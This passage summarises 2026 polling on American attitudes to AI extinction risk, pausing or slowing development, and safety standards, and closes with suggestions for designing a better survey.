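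Worry had become widespread by autumn 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Politico in which 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have been undecided and others may have doubted that a pause would work, so we cannot conclude that they accepted the risk.

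Most Americans want something between a ban and the present pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% considered safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought their country had to compete. Its respondents thought companies and the government should share responsibility for managing AI, and tended not to trust companies to do it alone.

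These polls give politicians good reason to take the decision away from companies, but they don't support any particular limit, and they cover only the United States. A useful survey would have to specify the benefits, who would receive them, the period and what would happen if people refused. It would also need to include other countries and describe the same risk in different ways, because a person who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction might change their mind on hearing that it equals 8.2 million expected deaths. The pollster would need to know which answer they stand by.
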